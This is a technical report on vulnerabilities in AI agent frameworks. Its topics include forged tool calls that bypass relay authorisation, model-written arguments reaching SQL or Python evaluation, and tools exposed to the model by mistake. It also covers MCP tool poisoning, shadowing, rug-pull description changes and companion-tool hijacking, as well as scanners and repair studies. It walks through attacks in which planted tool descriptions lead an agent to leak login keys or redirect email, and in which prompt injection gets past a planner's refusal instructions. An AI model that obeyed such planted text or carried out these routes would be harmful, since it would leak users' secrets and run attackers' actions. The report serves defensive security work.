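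Vercel's AI SDK is a toolkit for building AI applications. Two of its packages, `@ai-sdk/harness-codex` and `@ai-sdk/harness-opencode`, connect an application to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. The coding agent works inside a sandbox, but the application can give it tools that run outside, on the host, such as one that deploys a new version of a website or looks up a password. A relay carries the agent's calls to these tools out of the sandbox.

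NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*, on the Codex package, and *CVE-2026-64651 Detail*, on the OpenCode package, describe the same error in how the relay checked whether requests were genuine. The relay accepted requests from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. A command line shows how a program was started, but it doesn't prove that a model requested a tool call. Other code in the sandbox could therefore use any tool the host had made available, including secret lookups and calls to cloud services, without a matching tool call from the model.

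An attacker needed untrusted code already running in the sandbox, on Linux, during an active session with at least one host tool. This is plausible because coding agents routinely install and run other people's software. NVD gives a malicious dependency and a build script as examples of how the code might get there. A sandbox is meant to contain such code, but the relay let it reach the tools outside.

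Vercel fixed the Codex package in version 1.0.29 and the OpenCode package in 1.0.28, but two errors in the published records could mislead someone looking for the right update. The description of the Codex flaw names the OpenCode package, though the product field is correct in Lutra Security's *AI SDK Codex Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* (2026), a copy of the record. Lutra Security's *AI SDK OpenCode Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* (2026) reproduces a version field that lists every version below 1.0.29 as affected, which contradicts the description. Version 1.0.29 or later of either package includes the fix.

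The repaired relays accept a request only with a one-time authorisation that soon expires. The authorisation must match the tool's name and input exactly and derive from a model event that the connecting software observed. In the shop example, an authorisation for 40 dollars on order A-1042 would not work for 400 dollars, nor would it work twice. This resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's capability, except that each authorisation covers a single action.

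Of the three vendors' repairs, Vercel's comes closest to proof of origin. AWS closed one way for callers to insert a tool call, and Google now checks a confirmation against the history, which works only if the history is trustworthy. Vercel's relay ties each execution to a specific model output. None of these repairs can establish whether the call was justified.

### Severity and known exploitation

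CVSS, the usual scale for the severity of software flaws, runs from 0 to 10. The scores below use its version 4.0.

| | AWS AgentCore harness | Google ADK for Python | Vercel's Codex and OpenCode packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | CVE-2026-18830 | CVE-2026-18236 | CVE-2026-64650 and CVE-2026-64651 |
| What was not checked? | Whether the model wrote the tool call in the last message | Whether a confirmation matched a recorded call to a tool that belonged to the agent and needed confirmation | Whether a model's tool call lay behind the request |
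| What did an attacker need? | An authenticated account | The ability to write session events | Code in the sandbox, on Linux, in a session with host tools |
| Severity | 8.6 (high) | 9.3 (critical) | 6.3 (medium) for each |
| Fix | On AWS's servers, by July 31, 2026 | Version 2.5.0 | Versions 1.0.29 and 1.0.28 |

These scores are a poor guide to which flaw a particular developer should worry about most. Google scored its own flaw assuming that an attacker needs no privileges and can severely affect both ADK and other systems. That fits an application whose session history is open to strangers, but overstates the danger for one that protects its history well. AWS assumed an attacker with low privileges and no effect on other systems in its score, which INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reproduces in detail. The Vercel flaws score lower partly because the attacker must already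 be inside the sandbox, although the possible harm to outside systems is rated high. A company that runs coding agents on unfamiliar repositories may have more reason to worry about a Vercel flaw scored 6.3 than about Google's, scored 9.3.

No confirmed exploitation is known for any of the four. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) shows an official assessment of "none" for exploitation of the AWS flaw, and the flaw is not on the list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. OpenCVE (2026) shows the same for ADK, but the ADK assessment dates from July 29, the day the record was published, so it is little evidence of what happened after the Black Hat talk. Google's scoring indicates that a proof of concept exists.

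One database entry, however, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-61722*, mentions reports of real-world incidents involving the Codex package, but it names no incident or source. The CVE record doesn't mention any such reports, so the claim remains unconfirmed.

The lack of confirmed cases is only moderately reassuring, because a forged call can look much like a normal one afterwards. AWS says the API logs for AgentCore Runtime, on which the harness runs, include the caller's identity, the time, the source address and the response status. These could be identical for a forged refund and an ordinary question about a lamp. An investigator would need a trace that records model turns and tool runs in order, to look for a tool that ran without a model turn requesting it.

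### When a resume feature becomes a flaw

Strands does something very similar on purpose. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* explains that the Python version trusts any input other than a string when a developer invokes an agent. If the most recent message contains a tool call, the agent runs that tool directly, without calling the model, so whoever wrote the tool call chooses the tool and its arguments.

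Running a tool call saved in the history is useful for resuming a run. Suppose the model proposes a refund, and the server goes down before the function starts. When the run resumes, the history ends with a tool call that hasn't been executed. Asking the model again would take another turn and might produce a different call, perhaps for a different amount. If a manager had already approved the original refund, running the saved call would be the better choice.

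The definition of the failure has to apply to the whole application. Applied literally to the dispatcher alone, it would always count this feature as a failure, because the dispatcher runs the call without establishing where it came from. But an application can establish the origin earlier by controlling who writes to the history. If only the application can write to the store, and it saves only what the framework produced, then every tool call in the store came from a model turn. The feature becomes a flaw when someone else can shape the history and nothing checks it before the dispatcher acts on it.

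Strands draws roughly the same boundary. It treats history as trustworthy if the application produced it or saved it to storage that only the application can write to. A request body or a snapshot from a source the developer doesn't control is untrusted. An attacker who alters a stored checkpoint bypasses this boundary.

The behaviour AWS patched in its harness matches the behaviour that Strands documents, but callers of the harness supplied their own messages. That change of setting made previously sound code unsafe, as happened with Hardy's compiler.

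AWS also has an operation, `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand`, that runs commands in an agent's session without involving a model. This is not a flaw, because the operation requires its own permission, which an administrator can withhold from people who are only supposed to talk to the agent. In the harness, by contrast, anyone with permission to send a message could also run a tool.

In Strands, one function accepts both a customer's question and a trusted history, and the type of the data determines which it is. This is risky because a developer who expects text but forwards whatever the request contains may unknowingly let a stranger supply the trusted history. The string check that AWS asks for on AgentCore Runtime addresses this, but each developer has to know about it. A separate function for resuming a run would be closer to the principle of fail-safe defaults, because developers would have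 to call it deliberately.

Some applications have to accept history that a caller can influence. For these, Strands recommends removing tool calls from the end of the history until the final message contains none. One pass isn't always enough, because deleting a message that holds only a tool call can leave a final message that contains another. Refusing the whole request, as AWS's harness now does, avoids this problem. A developer could put the check in a hook that AWS's security blog recommends for validating inbound data. The hook runs before any model inference or tool execution and can block the request.

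### Forged tool results

Removing tool calls does not prevent forged tool results. Strands Agents warns that a result the application did not produce can misrepresent what a tool returned and influence the model's next step. This risk applies to both its Python and TypeScript SDKs, but only the Python SDK directly runs a trailing tool call.

Suppose an attacker forges a `look_up_order` result to show that the customer's lamp arrived broken, and the model responds by calling `issue_refund`. Here the model did run but was misled, so the case is closer to prompt injection. Even Vercel's strict authorisation would accept the refund, because a genuine model turn produced the call. To prevent this, the application needs to verify the origin of tool results as well as tool calls. The refund function can also look up the order again in the shop's database instead of relying on the history.

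AWS's harness now controls results more tightly for inline functions, which are tools that run in the customer's own code. When the model calls one, the harness stores the call in the session and waits. The application then sends back only the result, which has to match the pending call. If the application also sends a copy of the call, the harness uses the stored call instead. A duplicate, stale or replayed result cannot resume the run.

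This establishes that a result answers a real call, but not that its content is true. AWS suggests inline functions for human approval, with a tool called `approve_purchase` as an example. Whatever the calling code returns becomes the approval decision. AI SDK's *Harnesses* also describes tools whose results come from a browser or a user. That works well for a customer's choice of delivery date, but if the shop used it for refund approvals, the customer's browser would supply the manager's decision. The shop's server should return that result instead, after checking that a manager made the decision.

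## Tool arguments trusted as if the developer had written them

Even when a dispatcher can prove that a model turn produced a tool call, the arguments may be malicious. An attacker who plants text in a delivery note can influence both which tool the model chooses and what order number it fills in. The tool fails if it passes such an argument to an interpreter or shell, or puts it in a database query or file path, as though the developer had written it, without checking what the argument will do there.

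A schema check can't show that an argument is safe, because whether a string does harm depends on the program that reads it. If the schema requires only that `order_id` be a string, program code passes the check, and so does the path to a file of passwords.

Suppose `look_up_order` fetches orders with SQL, the usual language for database queries. A developer could write the query in either of these ways:

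```python
# The order number becomes part of the command
db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = '{order_id}'")

# The order number travels separately, as data
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?", (order_id,))
```

The first version is open to SQL injection because an order number that contains SQL can change the query. In the second, the database treats the value as an order number whatever characters it contains.

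Developers can stop the database from executing a malicious order number as code even if they can't stop the model from producing one, so this failure is easier to fix than prompt injection itself. The tool must still check that the order belongs to the user making the request.

Some tools, such as code interpreters, run model-written code on purpose. A code interpreter is an example of this failure if it runs the code inside the application, with access to the payment key, but not if its designers assumed that the code might be hostile and confined it to a sandbox.

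### A search value that became code

The Python version of Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's older agent framework, had this flaw. Security researchers at Microsoft demonstrated it with an agent that finds hotels. The agent's `search_hotels` tool took a city as its argument and searched records in an in-memory vector store, a database that finds records by similarity of meaning. Before comparing meanings, the search applied an exact filter, for instance to keep only hotels in Paris.

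By default, the framework built this filter by inserting the city into a line of Python and evaluating the line as code. The city sat between quotation marks, so Python compared "Paris" with each record. A value containing its own quotation mark was also a valid string, and the framework did not block it. That quotation mark could end the quoted text early and leave Python to read the rest as code.

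The attack worked only if the attacker could influence the agent's input and the agent's search tool used this store with the default settings. The researchers used a single prompt to start the calculator program on the machine running the agent, and a real attacker could have started a harmful program instead. Developers who relied on the default filter had not written the dangerous line and may not have known it existed.

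The flaw, CVE-2026-26030, became public in February 2026. Microsoft published the researchers' account in May, along with details of a second flaw that exposed a file function to the model by mistake. *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, CERT.hr, rates the severity 9.9 out of 10 under CVSS 3.1. The score measures the danger to an affected agent and doesn't account for how many agents use the store. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), the official record, version 1.39.4 contains the fix, and developers who can't upgrade should avoid the in-memory store in production.

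Upgrading doesn't reveal whether anyone had already exploited the flaw. Microsoft advises looking for unexpected programs or network connections that the agent's process started while the vulnerable version was installed. If there are any, the owner should treat the machine as compromised and replace every credential the agent could reach.

### Blocklists and allowlists

Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen that a filter might contain harmful code. Before evaluating a filter, the framework parsed it into a syntax tree and applied two checks. The filter had to be a single lambda expression (a short unnamed function), and it could not contain any name on a list of dangerous ones. The framework then evaluated the filter with Python's built-in functions removed, to limit what code that passed the checks could do.

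All three safeguards failed against the researchers' prompt. The first check confirmed only that the filter was a valid lambda expression, which can still contain harmful code. The list of dangerous names lacked several that the researchers used. Removing the built-in functions did not stop the attack, because code can still reach powerful parts of Python through ordinary objects. The researchers also noticed that the validator ignored one way of referring to an object's contents, so even a listed name could have passed if written that way.

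A blocklist, or list of forbidden items, protects a program only if it covers every dangerous item and every way of writing it, which is close to impossible in a language as flexible as Python. An allowlist accepts only the items it lists, which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to text.

Microsoft's fix has four layers:

- The filter may contain only permitted kinds of expression, such as comparisons, arithmetic, fixed values and combinations with "and" or "or".
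- It may call only functions on a list of safe ones.
- It may not use certain attributes that lead from an object into Python's internal structure.
- The only bare name it may use is the one that stands for the record under examination.

Of these four layers, the third is still a blocklist and the others are allowlists. The blocklist now covers a much smaller range of expressions, so a gap in it matters less. All four layers inspect the filter as code. For a simple search by city, a framework could avoid the problem by comparing the stored city with the requested one directly, just as the safer SQL query keeps the order number out of the command. Evaluating a filter as code gives developers more flexibility, but the framework then needs these checks.

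An allowlist can also be much simpler. If the shop's order numbers are always one letter, a hyphen and four digits, the tool can reject anything else before it reaches the database. A free-text field, such as the body of an email, can't be restricted so narrowly, so the developer has to rely on keeping the text separate from any command.

### Package names in the AgentCore SDK

AWS fixed `install_packages()`, a method in its Python SDK for AgentCore, twice within about five weeks. The method installs Python packages in a Code Interpreter sandbox. It puts the package names it is given into a shell command for pip, Python's package installer.

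AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-12530* (June 17, 2026) explains that the method screened the names with an incomplete blocklist, so a crafted name could add options to the pip command. One option could make pip fetch packages from an attacker's server, and another could expose files in the sandbox. The flaw affected versions from 1.1.3 up to but not including 1.6.1.

A second AWS bulletin, *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), reported on July 23 that crafted names might still let an authenticated user run commands in the sandbox. This flaw affected every version before 1.18.1, so developers who had installed the June fix had to upgrade again. AWS credits the researcher Sergio Garcia with reporting both flaws, the second jointly with BeyondTrust Phantom Labs.

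The application's own code calls `install_packages()` and supplies its argument, so a model or user can influence that argument only if the developer passes on something they wrote. A data analysis agent might do this by letting the model list the packages its analysis needs. If the developer hard-coded the package names, outsiders can't exploit the flaw. AWS's June advice warned against passing strings that users or other outsiders could influence, and its July advice explicitly mentioned "model-generated input".

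The sandbox also limits the damage. Where the model can already run any code in the same sandbox, the flaw probably gives an attacker little that prompt injection wouldn't. It matters more where users may choose packages but not run code, or where the application relies on packages coming from a trusted server. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) gives the June flaw a severity of 7.3 under CVSS 3.1. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) gives the July flaw 7.3 under CVSS 3.1 and 8.4 under CVSS 4.0.

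For developers who could not upgrade, AWS recommended an allowlist both times. In June it was a fixed list of approved packages in the application's code. In July AWS added that applications that have to accept new names should check them against the strict naming rules of PyPI, Python's public package index. These rules stop a name from turning into an option or a command, but unlike the fixed list, they don't keep out a malicious package with a valid name.

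### From LangChain's maths tool to a survey of frameworks

This mistake was more obvious in early agent frameworks. Models in 2023 were unreliable at arithmetic, so LangChain offered a component, LLMMathChain, that had the model turn a question into code and then ran the code. Another component, PALChain, also executed what the model wrote. An attacker who could influence the question could influence the code. Both flaws, CVE-2023-29374 and CVE-2023-36258, have a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

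In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2024), Liu, Deng and colleagues investigated how common such flaws were. Their tool, LLMSmith, starts from functions that execute code and works backwards through a framework's source to find which of its public functions lead to them. They then checked by hand whether an attacker could control the input to the last function in each call chain.

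Researchers examined 11 frameworks and found 20 flaws, five of them in LangChain. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and the other allowed an attacker to read and write files. Developers had confirmed 17 when the paper appeared. The call chains were mostly short, averaging between two and six function calls depending on the framework. Auto-GPT had two call chains that led to code execution, but the researchers did not count these as flaws because it ran the code in a separate container.

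A flaw in a framework doesn't always make the applications built on it vulnerable. The researchers collected 51 applications that might have inherited such a flaw and successfully attacked 17, running code in 16 and using SQL injection in the other. They had selected applications likely to use the affected functions, so the one-third success rate can't be generalized to all agents.

In 2025, Langroid, another framework, disclosed a similar flaw, in which an agent evaluated an expression that the model had written into a query plan. The flaw in Semantic Kernel's filter was disclosed a year later. In both cases, the evaluated code was a small part of a search feature, so it is harder to spot in a review than a component plainly meant to run programs.

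### Tools that search for these flaws

Security researchers call untrusted data "tainted" and trace it from its source to a sink, an operation where it could do harm. In an agent, the path from a user's message to a database query passes through the model, and analyzing the source code cannot determine what the model will write. Some researchers therefore scan the code and treat everything the model supplies as tainted, while others run the agent and see what reaches the sink.

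| | LLMSmith (2024) | AgentFuzz (2025) | Agent Audit (March 2026) | AgentLens (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does it search? | Traces calls back from code execution | Runs the agent on generated prompts | Scans code and configuration files | Maps possible paths, then tests them in conversations |
| Test set | 11 frameworks | 20 agents with web services | 22 samples with 42 known flaws | 5 coding agents |
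| Flaws found | 20 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| False alarms | 7 of 51 call chains | None | 6 | None in a separate test on OpenClaw |
| Main limitation | People must check the data flow | Misses attacks that need several steps | Follows data only within one function | The total number of flaws is unknown |

The numbers of flaws in the table are not comparable, because each tool had a different test set and looked for different things.

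*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, which uses fuzzing, or running a program on many generated inputs to see what goes wrong. AgentFuzz finds the sinks in an agent's code and has a language model write ordinary requests that should lead the agent to each one. It tracks how close each request gets, rewrites the promising ones, and reports a flaw only if a harmless test value reaches the sink. The 34 flaws affected 14 of the 20 agents, and the researchers confirmed that an attacker could exploit every one.

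The same researchers ran LLMSmith on the 20 agents. It found ten of the flaws and raised 332 false alarms, often because a chain of calls led to a dangerous function but no user could control the value passed to it. AgentFuzz's recall, the share of real flaws it found, was 97 percent. But the researchers calculated this from the 35 flaws that either tool or their own checks had found, so it doesn't account for flaws that all of them missed. They also inspected 83 randomly chosen sinks that AgentFuzz had passed as safe, and one was vulnerable. If that rate held for the rest of the roughly 800 sinks, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws, but this estimate is very rough because it rests on a single case.

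Four of those 83 sinks were safe because developers had strictly limited the values that could reach them. BiSheng, for example, allowed only certain numeric values to reach one function that evaluates code. Other developers relied on the model to refuse. Microsoft's TaskWeaver instructed its planner to reject requests that posed a security risk. Of the 34 flaws, 14 required the researchers to use prompt injection to get past such instructions or the model's own refusals, and they succeeded in all 14. Five also required them to escape restrictions on the code itself.

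*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a code scanner that identifies functions registered as tools in LangChain, CrewAI and similar frameworks. It gives more weight to a dangerous operation in these functions than in ordinary code, because the model may supply the arguments. It lowers its confidence in a finding when the code includes a safeguard such as a parameterised query. It scans 22,000 lines in less than a second, so developers can run it on every change.

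Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 flaws in its benchmark, while Semgrep and Bandit, two general-purpose code scanners, found 10 and 11. But its developers built the benchmark, and only 19 of the 42 flaws involve injection or code execution. Twelve are exposed credentials and ten are errors in MCP configuration, and Semgrep found just one of those. Agent Audit's fourfold advantage over Semgrep is therefore partly due to categories that Semgrep wasn't designed to cover. Agent Audit found all 19 injection and execution flaws, but it doesn't follow data from one function to another, so it could miss a path like those LLMSmith traced across several files.

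*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined both approaches. It maps an agent's components, marks suspected weaknesses and existing safeguards on the map, and looks for paths from outside input to sensitive operations. Some operations become reachable only after several steps, so a language model then writes a realistic conversation for each path. On the five coding agents, 70 paths yielded 44 confirmed flaws, at an average of 40 minutes per agent.

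In the coding agent Aider, a project's README file could present a correctly formatted internal network address as a source of documentation, and Aider would request it once the user agreed. The confirmation did not protect the user because neither Aider's check for web addresses nor its download function examined where the address led. Two other flaws also involved correctly formatted arguments. They let file paths lead outside the agent's workspace when MetaGPT read files and when Roo-Code applied a patch.

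Not all of AgentLens's findings belong to this class. Of the 12 with CVE numbers, one concerns a login code sent without encryption, and others involve instructions that led an agent to write insecure software. On Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, AgentLens found 11 flaws, while its predecessors AgentFuzz and Agent Audit found three and none. On Aider, AgentLens found eight, AgentFuzz none and Agent Audit three. AgentLens's breadth complicates the comparison, since AgentFuzz was designed to find a narrower kind of flaw. Lv and colleagues also ran and judged all three tools themselves.

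What AgentLens misses is clearer from the test on OpenClaw, another open-source agent, where it found 15 of 20 publicly known flaws. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, might have read about these flaws in training, so the researchers also ran it three times without AgentLens. It found none of them in the first run and two in each of the others. Most of the result therefore seems to come from AgentLens's method rather than the model's recall. AgentLens still missed a quarter of the known flaws, so it can't show that an agent has none.

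### Can models repair the flaws?

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI coding agents could fix known flaws of this kind. The study started with 2,888 security flaws in 230 open-source AI components, of which only 41 required a language model to take part in the attack. In 20 of these, the model produced code or an expression that the software executed, and in seven it produced a database query. In another seven, it chose a tool or supplied the arguments for a sensitive action. Just over half of the 41 were critical, the highest severity category.

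The resulting benchmark, LiLCVE, also contains 75 flaws in AI software that attackers can exploit without involving a model. The researchers combined five repair agents with four models and gave each combination a description of the flaw to fix. A repair counted only if it blocked every test attack, including variations on the original, and kept the software working normally. The attacks used prepared model outputs, so the tests measured whether the software was safe once a model had been misled.

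On average, the 20 combinations repaired 25.8 percent of the 41 flaws, compared with about 37 percent of the other 75. The best combination, the repair agent OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, fixed 22 of the 41. OpenHands with the older GPT-4o fixed three. None of the four models is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, so current models may well do better.

It is less certain that a model's involvement makes a flaw harder to fix. In a simple comparison, the odds of a successful repair were about 42 percent lower for the 41 flaws, but they were only 22 percent lower once the researchers adjusted for all the other factors they considered, such as programming language and severity. They don't report whether the smaller difference was statistically significant.

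Repair success varied widely with the kind of flaw. OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex repaired 15 of the 20 flaws involving executed code, where the dangerous function is usually easy to identify. No combination of agent and model repaired more than two of the seven query flaws or two of the seven tool flaws. The most common failure was a patch that kept the software working but left some form of the attack open. Other patches stopped the attack but broke ordinary use.

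A flaw in LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, illustrates both problems. The framework ran model-written SQL on SQLite, a small database system, and a hostile query could create files on the machine. One repair agent added a blocklist of dangerous keywords, which also rejected harmless queries that used one of the words as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used an SQLite feature that permits or refuses each action before the database performs it, so their fix doesn't depend on how the query is worded.

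## Tools exposed by mistake and tools chosen through misleading descriptions

A model can call only the tools it is shown, and it chooses among them mostly by their names and descriptions. A framework can expose a function to the model that developers meant only for ordinary code, because nobody checked the tool registry against what they intended to include. An outsider can also write a description that steers the model to the wrong tool or makes it misuse the right one. This works when the framework passes the description to the model without checking who wrote it and whether it has changed since the developer approved it.

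### A download function the model should not have seen

Semantic Kernel's `SessionsPythonPlugin` lets an agent run Python code in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud. The sandbox has its own file system, so helper functions on the agent's side copy files in and out.

In the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, the `[KernelFunction]` attribute makes a function callable by the model. Microsoft's researchers found that a file-download helper had this attribute by accident, so Semantic Kernel offered it to the model as a tool. One of the helper's arguments set where to save the file on the agent's machine, and the helper accepted any path.

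This flaw, CVE-2026-25592, let anyone who could get a prompt injection into the agent's input write files on the agent's machine. The attacker could also influence the contents, because the model could first create the file in the sandbox. Windows runs programs in certain folders when a user signs in, so being able to write anywhere amounted to remote code execution.

The sandbox's isolation held. The file got out through a trusted function outside the sandbox, much as Vercel's relay let sandboxed code reach the host's tools.

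Microsoft's main fix was to remove the marking, so the helper is no longer exposed to the model as a tool. The developer's own code can still call it. Microsoft also added a check that works out the full path and compares it with a list of permitted directories. Both changes are in version 1.71.0 of the .NET kit.

The upload helper had a similar fault in both the .NET and Python versions. It accepted any local path, so a prompt injection could make the agent copy passwords or login keys from its machine into the sandbox. Microsoft added path protections for uploads too, but developers have to turn them on, so upgrading alone may not protect an agent that uploads files.

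As in the hotel search flaw in the same framework (CVE-2026-26030), the model could supply a dangerous argument. The unrestricted path was much less dangerous when only the developer's code could supply it, but a single marking exposed the function as a tool and let the model supply the path too.

A tool exposed by mistake is easy to miss, because it doesn't break anything and the model may never call it during testing. An automated test can help by comparing the tools the framework sends to the model with a written list of approved tools. If a new tool appears, the test fails until someone approves it and adds it to the list.

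Importing tools in bundles makes it more likely that a developer will expose one by mistake. *Les Dissonances*, a study by Li, Cui and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, notes that LangChain's documentation recommended importing whole toolkits so that the agent could choose the most suitable tool. The Gmail toolkit contains five tools. An agent that only drafts replies doesn't need all five, and under the principle of least privilege it should have only the ones it needs.

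A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can limit the list of tools it returns to those the caller has permission to use. A courier's server could, for instance, omit the tool for redirecting parcels from the list it sends to the shop. A reviewer with a different account may therefore see a different list, so a test of which tools are exposed to the agent has to use the agent's own credentials.

### Tool poisoning

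According to *ToolTweak* (2025), a paper on attacks against tool selection, models most commonly choose tools based on their names, descriptions and argument schemas. The developer wants the model to follow the description of `issue_refund`, but the model reads the courier's tool descriptions in the same input and may follow those too.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions in a tool's description that the model can read but the user can't see. It is a form of indirect prompt injection. The planted text reaches the model with the tool list, before the agent fetches any outside data.

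The company tested this on Cursor, a coding agent, with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description led the model to read private files on the user's machine, including a login key, and pass their contents to the tool in an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call but showed a simplified version of it. Even the expanded view hid the stolen key, so the user believed they were approving a sum.

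The weakness here was partly in the client, the program that connects to the server and shows its tools to the user. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found significant vulnerabilities, particularly in clients.

Invariant Labs recommends that clients show users the full tool description and make clear which parts the model sees. That would expose a crude attack only if someone read the text and recognised it as malicious. Strong wording isn't a reliable sign of malice, since Li and colleagues found phrases such as "ALWAYS USE THIS" in popular, legitimate tools. In an application like the shop's, customers can't be expected to review descriptions, so the developer has to do it before release.

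A server can also attach annotations to a tool that label its behaviour, for example as read-only or destructive (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026, *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*). If a client skips approval for tools labelled read-only, a malicious server can put that label on a tool that deletes files, and the tool will run without approval. MCP's current rules require clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

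A client can follow this rule by ignoring the label when it decides whether to ask for approval. It can't ignore descriptions, because the model needs them to use the tools. In spring 2026, Model Context Protocol contributors were discussing draft proposals for further annotations on trust and sensitivity. More labels would help clients describe tools from honest authors more precisely, but they wouldn't reveal a dishonest author's tool, because the author writes its labels.

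### Name collisions and shadowing

A name collision occurs when two tools in an agent's registry have the same name. Suppose the courier's server also offers a tool called `issue_refund`, for lost parcels. The model might choose the shop's tool while the dispatcher runs the courier's, or the other way round.

When tools from different servers share a name, the MCP specification suggests prefixing each name with a server identifier. It advises against using the name a server reports for itself, because two servers can report the same one. The client should therefore assign the prefixes, such as `courier_` and `payments_`, so that the dispatcher can identify which tool a call refers to.

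Adding prefixes to an existing agent's tools also changes their names, so the developer has to update any approval list that identifies tools by name, as LangChain's does.

In shadowing, one tool's description changes how the model uses another tool. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and a malicious server that offered a bogus tool for adding numbers. That tool's description contained false instructions about email. When the user asked Cursor to email a named recipient, it sent the message to the attacker instead.

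The attack didn't require the agent to call the malicious tool. The only call in the log was to the trusted email tool, with the wrong address among its arguments. Willison uses "shadowing" more broadly, for any case where a malicious server overrides or intercepts calls to a trusted one.

Separate namespaces don't prevent shadowing. The two tools in this experiment had different names, and the dispatcher ran the one the model had chosen. The damage came from having both descriptions in one model's input. For stronger separation, the shop could give the courier's tools to an agent that only answers delivery questions, and keep them away from the agent that handles email and refunds. Text from the courier could still reach the second agent if the first one passes it on, and agents that choose each other by description have a similar problem.

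Invariant Labs recommends stricter boundaries and controls on data that moves between servers, and offers its own software for this. In a narrower application, an ordinary policy check would also have stopped the email attack. If the shop's `send_email` can send only to the address on the customer's account, a tool description can't redirect the message to another address.

### Descriptions that change after approval

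Some clients ask the user to approve a tool when first connecting to its server. But the server supplies the tool's description, and the server's operator can later replace a harmless version with a malicious one. Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull" and compares it to software packages that turn harmful in a later release. Through shadowing, the new description could then corrupt calls to trusted tools without the malicious tool appearing in the log.

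MCP allows a server's tool list to change. The server's response can specify how long the client may keep the list before fetching it again (five minutes in the protocol's example). When the list changes, servers that support change notices should send one to subscribed clients. A malicious server can omit the notice, so a client has to compare the lists itself to review changes.

Invariant Labs proposes pinning tool descriptions. When someone approves a tool, the client stores a hash of its description, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Each time the client receives the tool list, it recomputes the hash and, if the result differs, blocks the tool until someone has reviewed the new description.

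The hash should cover everything the model reads about the tool, including its name and arguments. Li and colleagues showed why with a tool presented as a location checker. A request hidden in the description of one argument was enough to get the user's current address from the agent, if the agent had it.

The hash has to come from the text that reaches the model, because comparing source code can miss changes to it. In LangChain, some toolkits create their tools when the agent starts and can load the names and descriptions from a remote server. A reviewer who reads the code then sees a harmless general description, while the model gets whatever the server sends, which can change between runs.

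Pinning doesn't help if the description was malicious when the developer approved it, or if the operator of a remote server changes the code behind an unchanged description. The courier's tracking tool, for example, could start returning planted instructions while its hash stays the same. Pinning the version of the server software prevents such code changes only if the developer runs that software and controls its updates.

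Publishers could also sign their descriptions with a private key, which would let the client confirm that the text came from the holder of that key and that nobody altered it. This would help against someone who tampers with a tool directory or impersonates the publisher. But a publisher who turns malicious, or a thief who steals the key, can also sign a new description. A client that accepts every correctly signed update therefore has no protection against a malicious update of this kind (a "rug pull"), and still needs to pin the version that someone reviewed.

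Reviewing each change takes work, and when most changes only correct spelling or examples, reviewers may begin to approve them without reading. A diff speeds up review, but a reviewer who looks at one tool alone can still miss its effect on another.

MCP's rules for tools require neither pinning nor signing, so client developers decide whether to use them. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published in May, concludes that implementers have to enforce secure defaults and also calls for clearer specifications. The latest revision of the protocol came out two months later. According to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, it moves critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

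### Companion tools that attach themselves to others

An agent may run a malicious tool whose description contains no suspicious instructions but offers a plausible service that seems to complement another tool, such as preparing that tool's input or checking its output. Li and colleagues studied how often agents run such tools. They call it "hijacking" when an agent runs the malicious tool just before or after the tool it targets. The malicious tool can then harvest data from the task or pollute the target's results.

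The researchers built a scanner, Chord, and ran it on tools from the public collections of LangChain and LlamaIndex. For each target tool, a language model wrote two malicious companion tools, one to run before it and one to run after. Chord then gave a test agent five different requests that called for the target tool. If a companion succeeded in fewer than three of the five, Chord could revise the companion's description and try again.

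The researchers collected 281 tools and tested the 66 that they could set up without a paid account or a complicated environment. A tool counted as vulnerable if the attack worked in either position at least once in five rounds. They confirmed the results by hand.

| | LangChain | LlamaIndex | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools tested | 37 | 29 | 66 |
| Hijacked | 27 | 23 | 50 |
| Data harvested | 27 | 21 | 48 |
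| Results polluted | 22 | 23 | 45 |

So about 75 percent of the tools were open to hijacking, meaning that at least one attempt in five succeeded. Among the tools that Chord hijacked, success was often much more frequent than that. In both frameworks, the median success rate was 100 percent for companions that ran before the target. For those that ran after it, the median was 60 percent in LangChain and 80 percent in LlamaIndex.

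In one run, the agent was looking up Netflix's share price, and the companion tool changed the company to Nike. An agent that trades shares could have placed the wrong order based on that answer. The search and finance tools that the researchers targeted didn't contain a bug in the usual sense. Many of them needed input in a particular format, so another tool could be presented as a way to prepare it.

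The attack works only if the malicious tool is already in the agent's registry, and the study didn't measure how often that happens. Li and colleagues argue that this condition is realistic because frameworks import tools in bundles and volunteers write many of them. Some platforms let anyone publish a tool without review. The 75 percent figure describes what can happen after a developer has installed a malicious tool, not the share of agents at risk.

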